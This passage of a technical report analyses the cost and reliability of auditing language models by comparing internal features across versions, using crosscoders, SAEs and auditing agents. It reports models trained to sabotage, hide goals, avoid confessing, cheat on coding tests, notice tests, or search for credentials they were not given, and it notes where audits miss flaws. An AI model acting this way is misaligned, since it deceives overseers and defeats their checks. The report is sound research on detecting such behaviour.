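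The eight are the clearest examples, so the number of real differences may be higher. The yield could also be quite different for larger or more closely related models. Anthropic had not yet applied the method to frontier models when it described it in March 2026.

The label filter lets through many false alarms because it selects features by topic, and a feature for a dangerous topic does not necessarily produce dangerous behaviour. Of Llama's 351 flagged features, 237 concern sexual content or violence. A model that refuses violent requests has to detect them, so such features are normal.

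Both models in each pair also had supposedly exclusive features for the same safety topics, including hacking, manipulation and jailbreaking. The two models refused prompts on these topics in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that they produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. If so, an auditor would be looking at a real internal difference but probably not a new risk.

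Sorting features by how exclusive they are to one model would not have shortened the search much. In a standard crosscoder trained on the same two models, the broad party-alignment feature ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so an auditor working down the list would have read almost 1,900 other features first.

### Estimating expert hours

Jiralerspong and Bricken don't report how many hours their checking took. The most useful published figure on expert time comes from a behavioural audit by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless versions. An automated agent tested the models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. A researcher who normally does this job then classified all five models correctly within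 the two hours allowed.

This comes to at most 24 minutes per model but is not a good estimate of v, the time needed to validate one suspect. The saboteurs did not try to hide, and some wrote openly about their goal. The researcher also only had to decide whether each model was a saboteur. He gave harmless models up to a 50 per cent chance of being saboteurs and noted warning signs that a real audit would have followed up. The exercise shows that an expert can work quickly through evidence that software has already scored and sorted.

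An estimate for features has to separate quick reading from full investigation. The next table does this for Qwen's 251 flagged features. It assumes five minutes to read each feature's label, examples and steered text, and four hours to design and interpret a custom test for each of the ten features that remain after this reading. Both times and the number of remaining features are guesses.

| Step | Features | Expert hours | Queries and computing |
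|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and transfer test | 251 | 0 | $129 |
| Reading the results | 251 | 21 | $0 |
| Purpose-written test | 10 | 40 | $268 |
| Total | | 61 | $397 |

At an assumed $150 per hour, the total is about $9,500, or $38 per flagged feature. Labor accounts for 96 per cent of that total, which is close to the $10,000 the invented budget allowed for validating 100 suspects at $100 each. One difficult case could make the estimate too low. For example, Anthropic's investigation of why Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's output needed several methods and would probably take more than four hours.

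### Why false alarms fall on people

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested their crosscoder on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but generally also produced more false positives. Some of these matched no real concept. In a real model, the detection test would often rule out such a feature at a cost of a few cents.

Other flagged features were shared concepts that the crosscoder had wrongly placed in an exclusive section. These are harder to filter out because they can have sensible labels and clear steering effects. The transfer test should catch many of them, but not if the translation between the models is poor. A person has to work out whether each remaining difference is real and whether it matters.

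If the comparison flags another 251 features and all of them are false alarms, testing them automatically adds $129, while having experts read them adds 21 hours, or about $3,100. Reading is also the larger expense when auditors train a second crosscoder to catch features that the first one missed. The training run costs only $72, but reading 100 extra flagged features would take more than eight hours. A plan that accepts more false alarms has to include this reading time.

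### What agents can take over

Software already does the labelling, flagging, steering and scoring. In the cross-architecture study, people checked 25 of Claude's similarity ratings against their own judgement, chose which features to pursue and designed the final tests.

Agents can do part of that remaining work. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three, tested on models in which researchers had planted problems.

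| Agent's task | Result | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Build a test for a given behaviour | 88% of runs told models with the behaviour from models without it | Specify the behaviour, check tests for subtle or rare cases |
| Search widely for concerning behaviour | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours | Review many transcripts |
| Uncover a hidden goal | 13% of single runs; 42% after combining many runs | Check the answer, investigate what the agent missed |

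The test-building agent is closest to what validation needs, because a feature's label suggests a behaviour to test. If the agent cut the expert's work on each purpose-written test from four hours to one, the total in the estimate above would fall from 61 to 31 hours, and v from $38 to $20 (before the cost of running the agent). However, the agent failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviours, where auditors most need a comparison of internals.

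Finding a hidden goal is harder, even for people. Three out of four human teams succeeded at the same challenge. The agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, which is why combining many runs helped. Anthropic developed the agents on the same model it used to test them, so the results may be too favourable.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a wider range of cases in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid confessing it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58 per cent with the best tool, which had another model write many varied prompts. A successful run can still leave a person with nine wrong guesses to rule out. Current models are much stronger than Haiku 4.5, so agents based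 on them would probably do better.

Giving the agent SAE features helped little overall. The one clear exception was a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent identified the bias in 8 of 16 runs with the features and in only 1 without them, though two of the prompting tools led to success in 15. Another model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agents asked general coding questions and missed it.

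Steering can also mislead an agent. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to problems they didn't have. Agents pursued these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Auditors therefore need supporting evidence from unsteered behaviour before they treat a confession under steering as a finding.

Auditors can't rely on an agent's summary either. In the sabotage exercise, the automated report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had described the sabotage correctly in most of the individual transcript summaries, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of them. Treutlein and colleagues found the other two saboteurs because a person read the highest-scoring transcripts. An auditor who validates hundreds of features should likewise read the top results individually.

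All these success rates come from planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that such results can vary with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### When a comparison shortens the work

The number of suspects in a diff-based audit depends on the changed share:

M′ = φ · q · N

Here φ is the share of changed features that the label filter flags. It was 4.1 per cent across the four models (1,063 out of 26,172). If the filter flagged features at the same rate in a fresh dictionary of 131,072, auditors would have about 5,300 to read. At five minutes each, this would take them roughly 440 hours, compared with 21 hours for Qwen's exclusive features. The time saved would be worth over $60,000, several times the cost of labelling the whole dictionary.

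Few auditors would read 5,300 features. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic chose in advance which concepts to follow, and this limited the number of suspect features. A comparison can easily add work relative to an audit like that, so an estimate of the savings should use the number of suspect features the team would have examined without a diff.

M′ is also uncertain because q is uncertain. With the range of q measured for the Gemma pair, 0.2 to 33 per cent, the formula gives between 11 and about 1,750 flagged features. Reading them would take between about 1 and 146 hours. The same range changed the saving only modestly when the number of suspects was fixed at 100.

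An old version that auditors already know also makes each check easier. They can give both versions the same 30 prompts without steering, which takes 60 answers. If the answers are alike, auditors can lower the feature's priority but not drop it, because a hidden behaviour may need a trigger that the prompts lack. If the versions share a pretrained base, auditors can usually add the same direction to both models, which avoids training a translation between them and the false scores a poor translation could produce.

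A comparison also helps an investigator decide where to look. The SAE tool in *AuditBench* showed features from a single model, with no earlier version to compare against. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another study in which an agent compared activations from before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than prompting-based methods did.

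### When it lengthens the work

Features that respond to several unrelated things take longer to check, because each meaning suggests a different behaviour to test. One exclusive feature in Qwen responded to texts about both the persecution of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and objectivism, a philosophy of individual rights. Shared features whose directions differ between versions may be quicker to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, that these often respond to a single token in a specific context.

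Chat-model and difference SAEs find more chat-specific features than a crosscoder does, so auditors have more features to read, though each should take less time. According to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, the chat-model SAE also makes it hard to detect old features that the model has started to use in new contexts.

Features with a clear label but no clear steering effect are the hardest to validate. Jiralerspong and Bricken list four such features that seemed relevant to differences between Qwen and Llama, including the Falun Gong feature and one for the origins of COVID-19. They suspect that these features represent details of a broader feature that does control behaviour. The prompts may also have been unsuitable. A feature that matters only when the model uses tools or writes code may have no visible effect on a 200-token answer to "Tell me something".

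If steering a feature is inconclusive, auditors can try prompts from the setting in which the feature is normally active, or remove the feature there and see whether the model's behaviour changes. More steering on the same prompts won't settle the question. Each attempt takes expert time and may still be inconclusive, so a plan should set a limit, perhaps two hours per feature, after which auditors record the feature as unresolved. They should count unresolved features separately from false alarms, because they have not shown that these features are harmless.

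## How the saving depends on a shared pretrained base

If a new version comes from the same pretrained base as the old one, auditors can usually keep the old dictionary and probably most of its labels. If the developer has pretrained a new base, auditors need a new dictionary and have to match or rewrite the labels. In both cases, validated findings are less likely to carry over, because further training can change what a feature does even when the same texts still activate it.

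### Four kinds of new version

The direction that represents a concept depends on the model's random starting weights and on what the model learns afterwards. Later training adjusts the existing weights and usually leaves most directions roughly in place, but a second pretraining run produces new ones. The table lists four kinds of new version, from the closest to the most distant. "Architecture" here means the layout of a model's layers and the width of its activations, and a tokenizer splits text into tokens.

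| New version | Old dictionary | Old labels | Old validated findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New post-training on the same base | Usable, sometimes after brief fine-tuning | Most, after spot checks | Steering tests need repeating |
| Continued pretraining of that base | Probably usable after fine-tuning if the added training was short | Many, but abstract concepts need checking first | Steering tests need repeating |
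| New base, same architecture | At best a starting point for a new one | Only where features match by activation | Hypotheses to test |
| New architecture or tokenizer | At best a starting point for a new one | Only where features match, after aligning tokens | Hypotheses to test |

The evidence is strongest for the top row and thinnest for the two in the middle.

### From base model to chat model

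Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested whether SAEs can be reused between base and chat models. For three small open models, they trained one SAE on the base version and another on the chat version, at the same middle layer. They replaced the chat model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model predicted the next token. "Loss recovered" in the next table is 100 per cent if predictions are as good as with the original activations, and 0 per cent if they are as bad as with the activations set to zero.

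| Chat model | SAE trained on | Loss recovered | Variance explained | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Chat | 99.0% | 69.2% | 101 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 98.9% | 60.9% | 126 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Chat | 95.8% | 76.1% | 27 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base | 97.6% | 59.2% | 18 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat | 99.4% | 79.1% | 60 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base | 25.3% | −1,499% | 219 |

For Mistral and Qwen, the base SAE does about as well as the chat SAE on loss recovered. That measure is lenient because its baseline sets a whole layer to zero, which is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. The researchers acknowledge that this baseline is unrealistic. Variance explained is a stricter measure, and the unexplained share rises from 31 to 39 per cent for Mistral and from 24 to 41 per cent for Qwen when the base SAE replaces the chat SAE. The extra error could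 contain concepts that chat training added.

Gemma v1 is the exception. Its variance explained is negative, which means the reconstruction is less accurate than a constant guess. The researchers attribute this to the unusually large difference between the chat and base versions' weights. A shared base is therefore not enough for reuse if post-training has changed the weights a lot.

The table also leaves out activations with extreme norms, which make up less than 1 per cent of the total and occur mainly at the start-of-text token and at line breaks. SAEs reconstruct these activations very badly when they come from the model the SAE wasn't trained on. With them included, the base SAE explains only 32 per cent of the variance in Mistral's chat version. Fine-tuning it on 5 million tokens raises this to 65 per cent, close to the 69 per cent of the chat SAE, which was trained on 800 million. Auditors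 who test an old SAE on a new version should check these tokens separately, or they may discard an SAE that needs only a little fine-tuning.

Most of these measurements used general text, such as web pages and books. Both Mistral SAEs did worse on the chat version's own answers to about 50 instructions, where the chat SAE explained 54 per cent of the variance and the base SAE 50 per cent. Kissane and colleagues did not count how many individual features had changed or test whether the fine-tuned features were still interpretable. Their results support reusing a dictionary but are only indirect evidence that its labels still fit.

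### Snapshots of one training run

Anthropic's published audits rely on this kind of reuse within a single training run. For the audit in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, staff used one SAE across post-training snapshots to compare an early snapshot with the finished model. They used the same checks as in the later Opus 4.6 audit. For each set of test prompts, they ranked the features by how much their average activity had changed.

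On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, the ten features whose activity had risen most included those for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. In one set of tests the team measured activity only on the prompts, so the rise could not simply reflect the model writing that it suspected a test. Without steering, the model took no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios. When the team suppressed certain directions, drawn from these features and related ones, it took misaligned actions in up to 8 or 9 per cent of the scenarios. Suppressing ten random features produced none. The team had used one reused dictionary to go from ranking features to confirming an effect on behaviour.

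The number of features that changed also depended on the text. Hardly any changed on documents like those used in pretraining. Many changed on ordinary chat questions, but most of those represented conversation formatting.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.5 and inspected the ten features whose activity increased most on each test. Features for storytelling became more active on tests of blackmail and research sabotage. The model might have come to treat these scenarios as fiction, but the team found the significance of the trend unclear. Reusing a dictionary makes a comparison easy to run, but the result may still be hard to interpret.

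For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again trained one SAE on a post-training snapshot and applied it to various early versions of the model. The team wanted to know why some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cheating on tasks, had become more common during post-training. It had difficulty tracing the increase to particular features, partly because the effect of steering with a feature often changed during training. An earlier steering result may therefore no longer hold, even if the feature's label is still accurate.

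Steering results were complicated even without further training. In one transcript, the model was searching for login credentials it had not been given. Amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model more likely to refuse, so it searched less. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but without refusals, because the model stuck to ordinary methods. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common and strong amplification made it rarer. If post-training shifts the balance between these effects, an auditor who reuses the old finding could get even the direction of the effect wrong. In the cost formula, auditors may therefore save work on labels (l) but should expect to repeat most of the validation (v).

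In all three audits, the SAE comparisons are between snapshots from a single training run. Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, using only the two models' output probabilities. The audits are therefore good evidence for reuse between snapshots but weaker evidence for reuse between releases.

### Whether reinforcement learning weakens reuse

The chat models in the 2024 test learned mostly from example conversations. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. In principle, this method could change a model's internals more, because the model can learn strategies that no example contained.

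*SAEPO* (2026), a paper on using an SAE to guide reinforcement learning, reports a small test. Researchers trained an SAE on web text with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, kept it fixed, and ran the same maths and code answers through the model before and after reinforcement learning. Of the 1,000 features most often active beforehand, 94.3 to 97.1 per cent were still in the top 1,000 afterwards.

The text and the dictionary stayed the same, so the 29 to 57 features that dropped out did so because the model changed. That is a small number, and some of them may have only just missed the cut-off. But the test covers the most common features, while those that matter for safety are often rare, and it used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and two kinds of task, a much smaller and narrower setup than a frontier training run. Anthropic's audits also show that an SAE can keep working through a frontier model's post-training.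 Together these results suggest that reinforcement learning leaves the dictionary largely usable but does more damage to old steering results.

Auditors can check this for a particular release by measuring the old SAE's reconstruction error on transcripts from the new training tasks and on ordinary text. If the error has risen much more on the transcripts, new concepts are the likely reason, and the saving on those tasks will be smaller.

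### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining can add knowledge as well as change behaviour, so it could create more new features than post-training does. The closest evidence comes from checkpoints from a single pretraining run.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on pretraining checkpoints and found that most features begin to form around a particular point, while more complex patterns emerge later. This is encouraging for reusing most of an old list of feature labels, but less so for an audit, since a concept like deception is presumably one of the complex ones.

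Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed features for grammar in three models with about 1 billion parameters. Instead of comparing the lengths of a feature's directions, they estimated how much each checkpoint relies on the feature to choose the right verb form. For two checkpoints their measure is

RelIE = |effect_new| / (|effect_old| + |effect_new|)

The effect is how much the model's preference for the correct form changes when the feature is set to zero. The researchers approximated it from gradients. A ratio near 1 means that only the newer checkpoint uses the feature for the task. An auditor could replace the grammar test with a safety test and use the same ratio to find features that look unchanged but have taken on a new role.

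In Pythia, one of the three models, accuracy on the grammar test stopped improving after about 4 billion tokens of training. Many of the most important features were the same at that point and at the end of training, at 286 billion tokens, but others mattered at only one of the two points. A feature for word fragments such as "-ists" faded, while one for prepositions appeared almost entirely in the last stage. A flat test score therefore doesn't show that the old labels still apply. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, early features were often specific to one language, and later ones responded to the same concept in several, so a label written for an English feature could become too narrow.

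These comparisons probably overstate how much a model changes between two releases, because the final Pythia checkpoint had been trained on about 70 times as much text as the 4-billion-token checkpoint. By contrast, DeepSeek made V3.1 by continuing to pretrain V3 on about 840 billion tokens, which added only 6 per cent to the original 14.8 trillion.

The kind of training text matters too. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes models trained on model-written text over several generations. SAEs from before this training fitted each generation worse than the last. The researchers compared each generation with a control that had continued training on real text, so the difference is due to the synthetic text rather than the extra training. The drift was largest in the deeper layers, and Anthropic's SAE for Mythos Preview reads a layer about two thirds of the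 way through the model. Developers mix model-written text into their training data, though this experiment relied on it much more heavily.

Even within one training run, a dictionary trained on one checkpoint can fail on another if the two are far enough apart. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies the matrix that turns the last activation into next-token scores in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. An SAE trained on the final version of this matrix did not fit early checkpoints. A dictionary trained on many checkpoints fitted both early and late ones with a single list of features, but it needed separate weights for each checkpoint.

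To measure how many features survive, *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains an SAE at every checkpoint, pairs features whose activations correlate at 0.5 or more, and follows the unbroken chains of pairs. Auditors who use this method need to allow for chance differences between SAEs. If these differences lost 5 per cent of the remaining features at each comparison, only about 60 per cent would survive ten comparisons, even if the model never changed.

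After brief continued pretraining, a sensible plan is to fine-tune the old SAE and keep its labels, then check the labels, starting with those for abstract concepts. No study described here measures how much text can be added before the old SAE stops being useful.

### A new base with the old architecture

A newly pretrained base with the old architecture can mislead auditors, because the old tools still run. The activations have the same number of entries, so the old SAE accepts them and the software reports active features with their old labels. But the two models may not use the same directions for the same concepts, in which case the labels may be meaningless. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's also fails without producing an error.

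Auditors may still be able to keep part of the old dictionary by moving it to the new model through the learned map described earlier. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* reports that initializing a larger model's SAE with one transferred from a smaller model reduced training compute by up to 50 per cent. Because the models differed in size, this isn't a direct test of two releases with the same architecture, but the method doesn't require different sizes. Auditors still have to run both models to learn the map, and they need to check the transferred features' labels as they would any others.

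The test materials carry over best. The pairs of contrasting texts that Anthropic uses to find features for concepts such as deception would work with a new dictionary from any base. Prompts, grading scales and lists of concerns carry over just as well. A team that keeps these materials will save expert time even when it has to replace the dictionary and all the labels.

If the tokenizer has stayed the same, auditors can also compare the models' outputs. For its comparison of Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4, Anthropic used a method called logit diff amplification. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token, and the method samples text from modified scores:

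amplified = new + α · (new − old)

With α at 0 the text comes from the new model, and with α at −1 it comes from the old one. Setting α to 1 exaggerates the differences between them, so a token that the new model scores at 3 and the old one at 2 gets a score of 4. Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often than Sonnet 4 that it might be in a test, and amplification made such remarks more frequent and often earlier. The method needs no dictionary or labels. It brings out rare behaviour but doesn't show which features cause it.

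### A crosscoder with a section for each model

For models with different architectures or tokenizers, Jiralerspong and Bricken developed the dedicated feature crosscoder. An ordinary crosscoder leaves it to training to determine which features are exclusive, while the dedicated version divides the dictionary into three sections beforehand. In their main experiments, 6,554 features belonged only to model A, another 6,554 only to model B, and the remaining 117,964 to both. The training loss is

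L = ‖x_A − D_A(f_A, f_S)‖² + ‖x_B − D_B(f_B, f_S)‖² + α · L_aux

Here f_A, f_B and f_S are the strengths of the features in the three sections, and D_A and D_B are the decoders that rebuild each model's activation. L_aux is a small term that revives unused features. Features in A's section are not used to rebuild B's activations, so errors in rebuilding those activations cannot push the features to become shared.

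In tests on artificial data, every type of crosscoder learned concepts exclusive to one model later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the dedicated version than for ordinary crosscoders. If auditors cut training short to save money, the first concepts they miss will be those unique to the new model.

The crosscoder needs pairs of activations for the same piece of text, which are hard to obtain when the models' tokenizers differ. One tokenizer might encode "1989" as a single token, while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers' procedure finds the pairs by working through both sequences together.

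1. Compare the next token from each model. If the text is the same, store the two activations as a pair.
2. If not, add tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until both sides match.
3. Store only the activation of the last token on each side, which should reflect the whole stretch of text.
4. If no match is possible, keep the pairs found so far and drop the rest of the text.

The procedure aligned at least 99.1 per cent of 1,000 sample texts for each pair of models. Most of the failures were chats with unusual characters, such as emoji or curly quotation marks. This loss is negligible for training, but it could matter more to an auditor studying attacks that use unusual characters to get around safeguards.

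### What the two comparisons found

Comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B revealed the political features described earlier, such as party alignment in Qwen, as well as narrower features for Hong Kong's political status and the Chinese government's position on "debt trap" diplomacy.

The other comparison was between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In the OpenAI model, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature that controls copyright refusals. When they amplified it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they suppressed it, the model tried to reproduce protected text but mostly made up the words. They had expected political features because of earlier research but had not known about this mechanism, so it is the better evidence that a comparison can reveal something nobody was looking for.

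The DeepSeek model also had a party-alignment feature. DeepSeek made this model by post-training Qwen's 8-billion-parameter base, so the feature may have come from the base. DeepSeek's training could also have produced it, and the researchers make no claim about where their features come from. An auditor who knew the lineage could first test Qwen's direction for this feature in the DeepSeek model, which takes far less work than discovering the feature again.

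Some old findings can serve as starting points even between unrelated models. The researchers took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without any dictionary, and translated it to Qwen. They picked the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it, then averaged those features' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with the result produced strikingly similar behaviour. An auditor can therefore test the translated direction instead of searching for one in the new model.

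### Exclusive representations and missing concepts

An exclusive feature is a representation that the other model lacks, but the other model may still have the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken note this about their main example. Llama may well have the concept of alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but it has no matching single direction that affects its behaviour in the same way. An audit report that lists exclusive features as new knowledge or abilities would overstate the difference between the models.

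Conversely, a low count of exclusive features does not show that two models are alike. In an ordinary crosscoder trained on Llama and Qwen, the researchers looked at the 500 features weighted most towards each model. For Llama, the median relative decoder norm was 0.88, so at most 250 of these features could pass Anthropic's cut-off of 0.95. That is under 0.2 per cent of the dictionary, and the limit for Qwen is the same. By this count alone, two models from different companies would have a changed share, q, about as low as that of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The count is informative only when auditors know how the two models are related.

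Chaudhari and colleagues also had trouble with the crosscoder's settings when they compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one. Fine-tuned pairs suit a reduced penalty on shared features, between a tenth and a fifth of the normal level, but this gave poor reconstructions for the two unrelated models, which needed about seven tenths. The features also did not form the three clear groups that fine-tuned pairs produce, so the count of exclusive features depends more on where the cut-off is set. Teams that move from comparing snapshots to comparing separately trained models should plan to tune the method again.

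### Mirror features

In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that the dedicated crosscoder can struggle with a base model and its fine-tuned version, even though the two are closely related. Each model's section filled up with features they called mirror features, pairs in which both models have an "exclusive" feature for much the same concept. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen the same pattern in ordinary crosscoders.

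The cause is still unknown, but the fixed size of the sections may contribute. If two versions differed as little as Gemma's base and chat models did under the stricter training rule, only about 240 features in a dictionary of 131,072 would be new. A section with 6,554 places would have about 6,300 left over, and the crosscoder could fill them with copies of shared concepts. Smaller sections might help, but they also lost some of the narrower features in the comparison of Llama and Qwen.

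Mirror features take up auditors' time because each one looks like a change. They can also hide real changes among thousands of near-duplicates. When two versions share a base, it is therefore usually better to start by applying or fine-tuning an old SAE, or by training an SAE on the difference in activations. The dedicated crosscoder is more useful when the bases differ and simpler methods don't work.

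### How often releases change their base

The best-documented lineage is DeepSeek's. The company released V3 in December 2024, then built R1, V3-0324 and R1-0528 by post-training the same base in different ways. V3.1 followed in August 2025 with continued pretraining. A month later, V3.2-Exp continued training from V3.1's weights but changed the attention mechanism, which controls how each token draws on earlier ones. The new mechanism skips most of the earlier tokens, so auditors would have to measure how well a dictionary from an earlier model still fits.

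None of DeepSeek's main releases in 2025 had a base pretrained from scratch. An auditor who followed them could have planned to reuse earlier audit work for nearly every release, and would have needed to start again only at the next full pretraining run.

The pattern is harder to establish for the most capable closed models. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the pretraining data in general terms and does not state whether the model shares a base with Claude Opus 4.6. Google has said that Gemini 3 Pro was not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier model, which suggests a new base. OpenAI does not usually disclose how its GPT releases are related. Model names do not resolve the question either, since a new version number can mean new post-training or an entirely new model.

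### Testing for a common base

When the weights are public, the test is simple. Auditors first check that the two models have the same number of layers, activation width and vocabulary. Then, for each large weight matrix W, they calculate

d = ‖W_new − W_old‖ / ‖W_old‖

If one model was trained from the other, d is normally well below 1. For two unrelated matrices of the same size and norm, it is close to √2, or 1.41, because their entries are uncorrelated. For related models, d also indicates how far later training has moved the weights, and a relatively large value suggests that the old dictionary may fail, as it did for Gemma v1.

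Outside auditors who can read activations but not weights can run the old version's SAE on the new version. If the SAE still explains most of the variance, as the base SAEs did for Mistral and Qwen, the two versions almost certainly share a base, because separate pretraining runs would not arrive at the same directions by chance. If the SAE fails, that is weaker evidence that the bases differ, since the SAE failed on Gemma v1's chat version even though that model shared a base with the one the SAE was trained on.

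Auditors who can only use a model through a paid API have to infer from indirect signs whether it shares a base with its predecessor. One sign is the number of tokens the API bills for a fixed text. Anthropic's newer models, for example, split text into more tokens than Opus 4.1 did, so the tokenizer has changed, and developers seldom change a tokenizer without pretraining a new base. An unchanged tokenizer is weak evidence of a shared base, because developers often keep the same one for several generations. A model that knows about more recent events has trained on newer text, but the developer could have either continued training an old base or started a new one.

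Asking the developer whether two versions share a base is far easier than inferring it from the models. The developer knows which base the new version came from, how many tokens of pretraining it added, and whether it changed the tokenizer or the layers. Disclosing this to an auditor reveals little about how the model works. If the developer won't answer, the auditor should budget as if the base were new and treat any work saved because the old SAE still passes its test as unexpected.

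## Testing whether the cheaper audit finds as much

The evidence on whether a diff-based audit detects as much as a full audit is indirect. In models with planted changes, older crosscoder designs missed roughly half of the changes. One training run can also miss features that another finds. Some ways of comparing models without a dictionary detect many of the same changes for far less money, so auditors should credit a crosscoder only with what it adds to these methods.

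### How a diff can save money by missing flaws

A flaw that the old version already had will show up as unchanged in a diff, so auditors who review only the changes lose a second chance to find it. Suppose a full audit has a 70 per cent chance of finding a given flaw. If auditors repeat the full audit on the next version, and the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91 per cent. If they review only the changes, it stays at 70 per cent. The same team with the same tools would tend to miss the same things, so the gain from repetition is probably smaller than 21 percentage points.

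The party-alignment feature in DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model may have come from the Qwen base. If so, a comparison with that base would list it as shared, and the auditors would know about it only if somebody had examined the base properly. Auditors could partly address this with little work by searching the old labels again using the current list of concerns, which may have grown since the first audit.

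A new version can also use a familiar feature in a new context. *Delta-Crosscoder* studied models that were fine-tuned on bad financial, medical or sports advice and then gave harmful answers on other subjects too. One feature controlled this behaviour. Adding its direction to the original model made that model misbehave as well, so the fine-tuning had activated an existing capacity instead of creating a new one. An auditor who looked only for new concepts would miss such a change. A reasonable safeguard is to compare how active each shared feature is in the two versions on the same text.

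Finally, missed flaws accumulate when auditors compare each version only with the one before. Suppose every version introduces one flaw, and an audit that covers a flaw has an 80 per cent chance of finding it. A diff covers only the newest flaw, while a fresh audit covers every flaw still in the model. The table shows the average number of undetected flaws.

| Version | Chain of diffs | Fresh audit every time |
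|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.25 |

The figures are invented, and they again assume that attempts are independent, which favours the fresh audits. But with diffs, the total number of missed flaws keeps rising however good each diff is, because a flaw that one diff misses counts as unchanged in every later one.

Small shifts in a feature's direction add up in a similar way. A feature with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to its predecessor passes a cut-off of 0.9. If each of five updates shifts the feature by this much, in unrelated directions, the similarities multiply and the feature ends up with a similarity of only 0.77 to the original. It would then fail a direct comparison with the original, even though it passed the check after every update.

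Auditors can avoid most of this by comparing each new version with the last one that had a full audit. Every flaw added since then shows up as a change again, so auditors get another chance to find it. However, more features will have changed, so auditors will have more labels to write. If 5 per cent of features change with each version, about 23 per cent will have changed after five versions.

### Misses on artificial data and altered models

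Only artificial data come with a complete list of differences. In the data that Jiralerspong and Bricken generated, each of the two simulated models had about 51 concepts that the other lacked. The researchers counted a concept as found if a feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction. Across five random seeds, the dedicated feature crosscoder outperformed two older designs most clearly when the dictionary had fewer features than the data had concepts, as is normal for real models. These results rank the designs, but they don't provide a detection rate for estimating how much audit work diffing saves, because each artificial concept is a single fixed direction and real concepts may not be.

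Altered models are more realistic. *Delta-Crosscoder* used ten, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had learned to give bad advice or to hide a secret word. One had learned a preference for cats from training on number sequences. For each model, the paper tested the three features weighted most towards the altered version by steering and by reading the texts that activated them.

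They found a feature that controlled the planted behaviour in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. BatchTopK training gave the more trustworthy count of changed features for the Gemma pair, so the crosscoder that is best for estimating q can be a poor choice for finding problems.

The researchers also compared two identical copies of a Llama model to check for false discoveries. Every feature not reserved as shared had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506, and steering with these features had no consistent effect.

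Ten successes out of ten is encouraging, but the sample is small. A method with a true success rate of 74 per cent would still succeed on all ten one time in 20. The researchers also knew what they had to find, and all ten models had been trained narrowly on one subject, which leaves unusually clear traces.

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a BatchTopK crosscoder predicts the side effects of fine-tuning a model or trying to remove knowledge from it. For a coding model fine-tuned to write insecure code, the method identified 63 per cent of the affected subjects on a general knowledge test and 68 per cent of the effects on a test of misaligned behaviour. Over 90 per cent of its predictions were correct on both tests, so an auditor who checked only precision would not have noticed that it missed about a third of the effects.

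### How many training runs a target requires

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five dedicated crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, but only three were identical except for the random seed. The other two reserved less space for exclusive features.

| Feature | Found in five runs | Found in the three with the same settings |
|---|---|---|
| Party alignment (Qwen) | 5 | 3 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 4 | 2 |
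| "Debt trap" lending (Qwen) | 3 | 2 |
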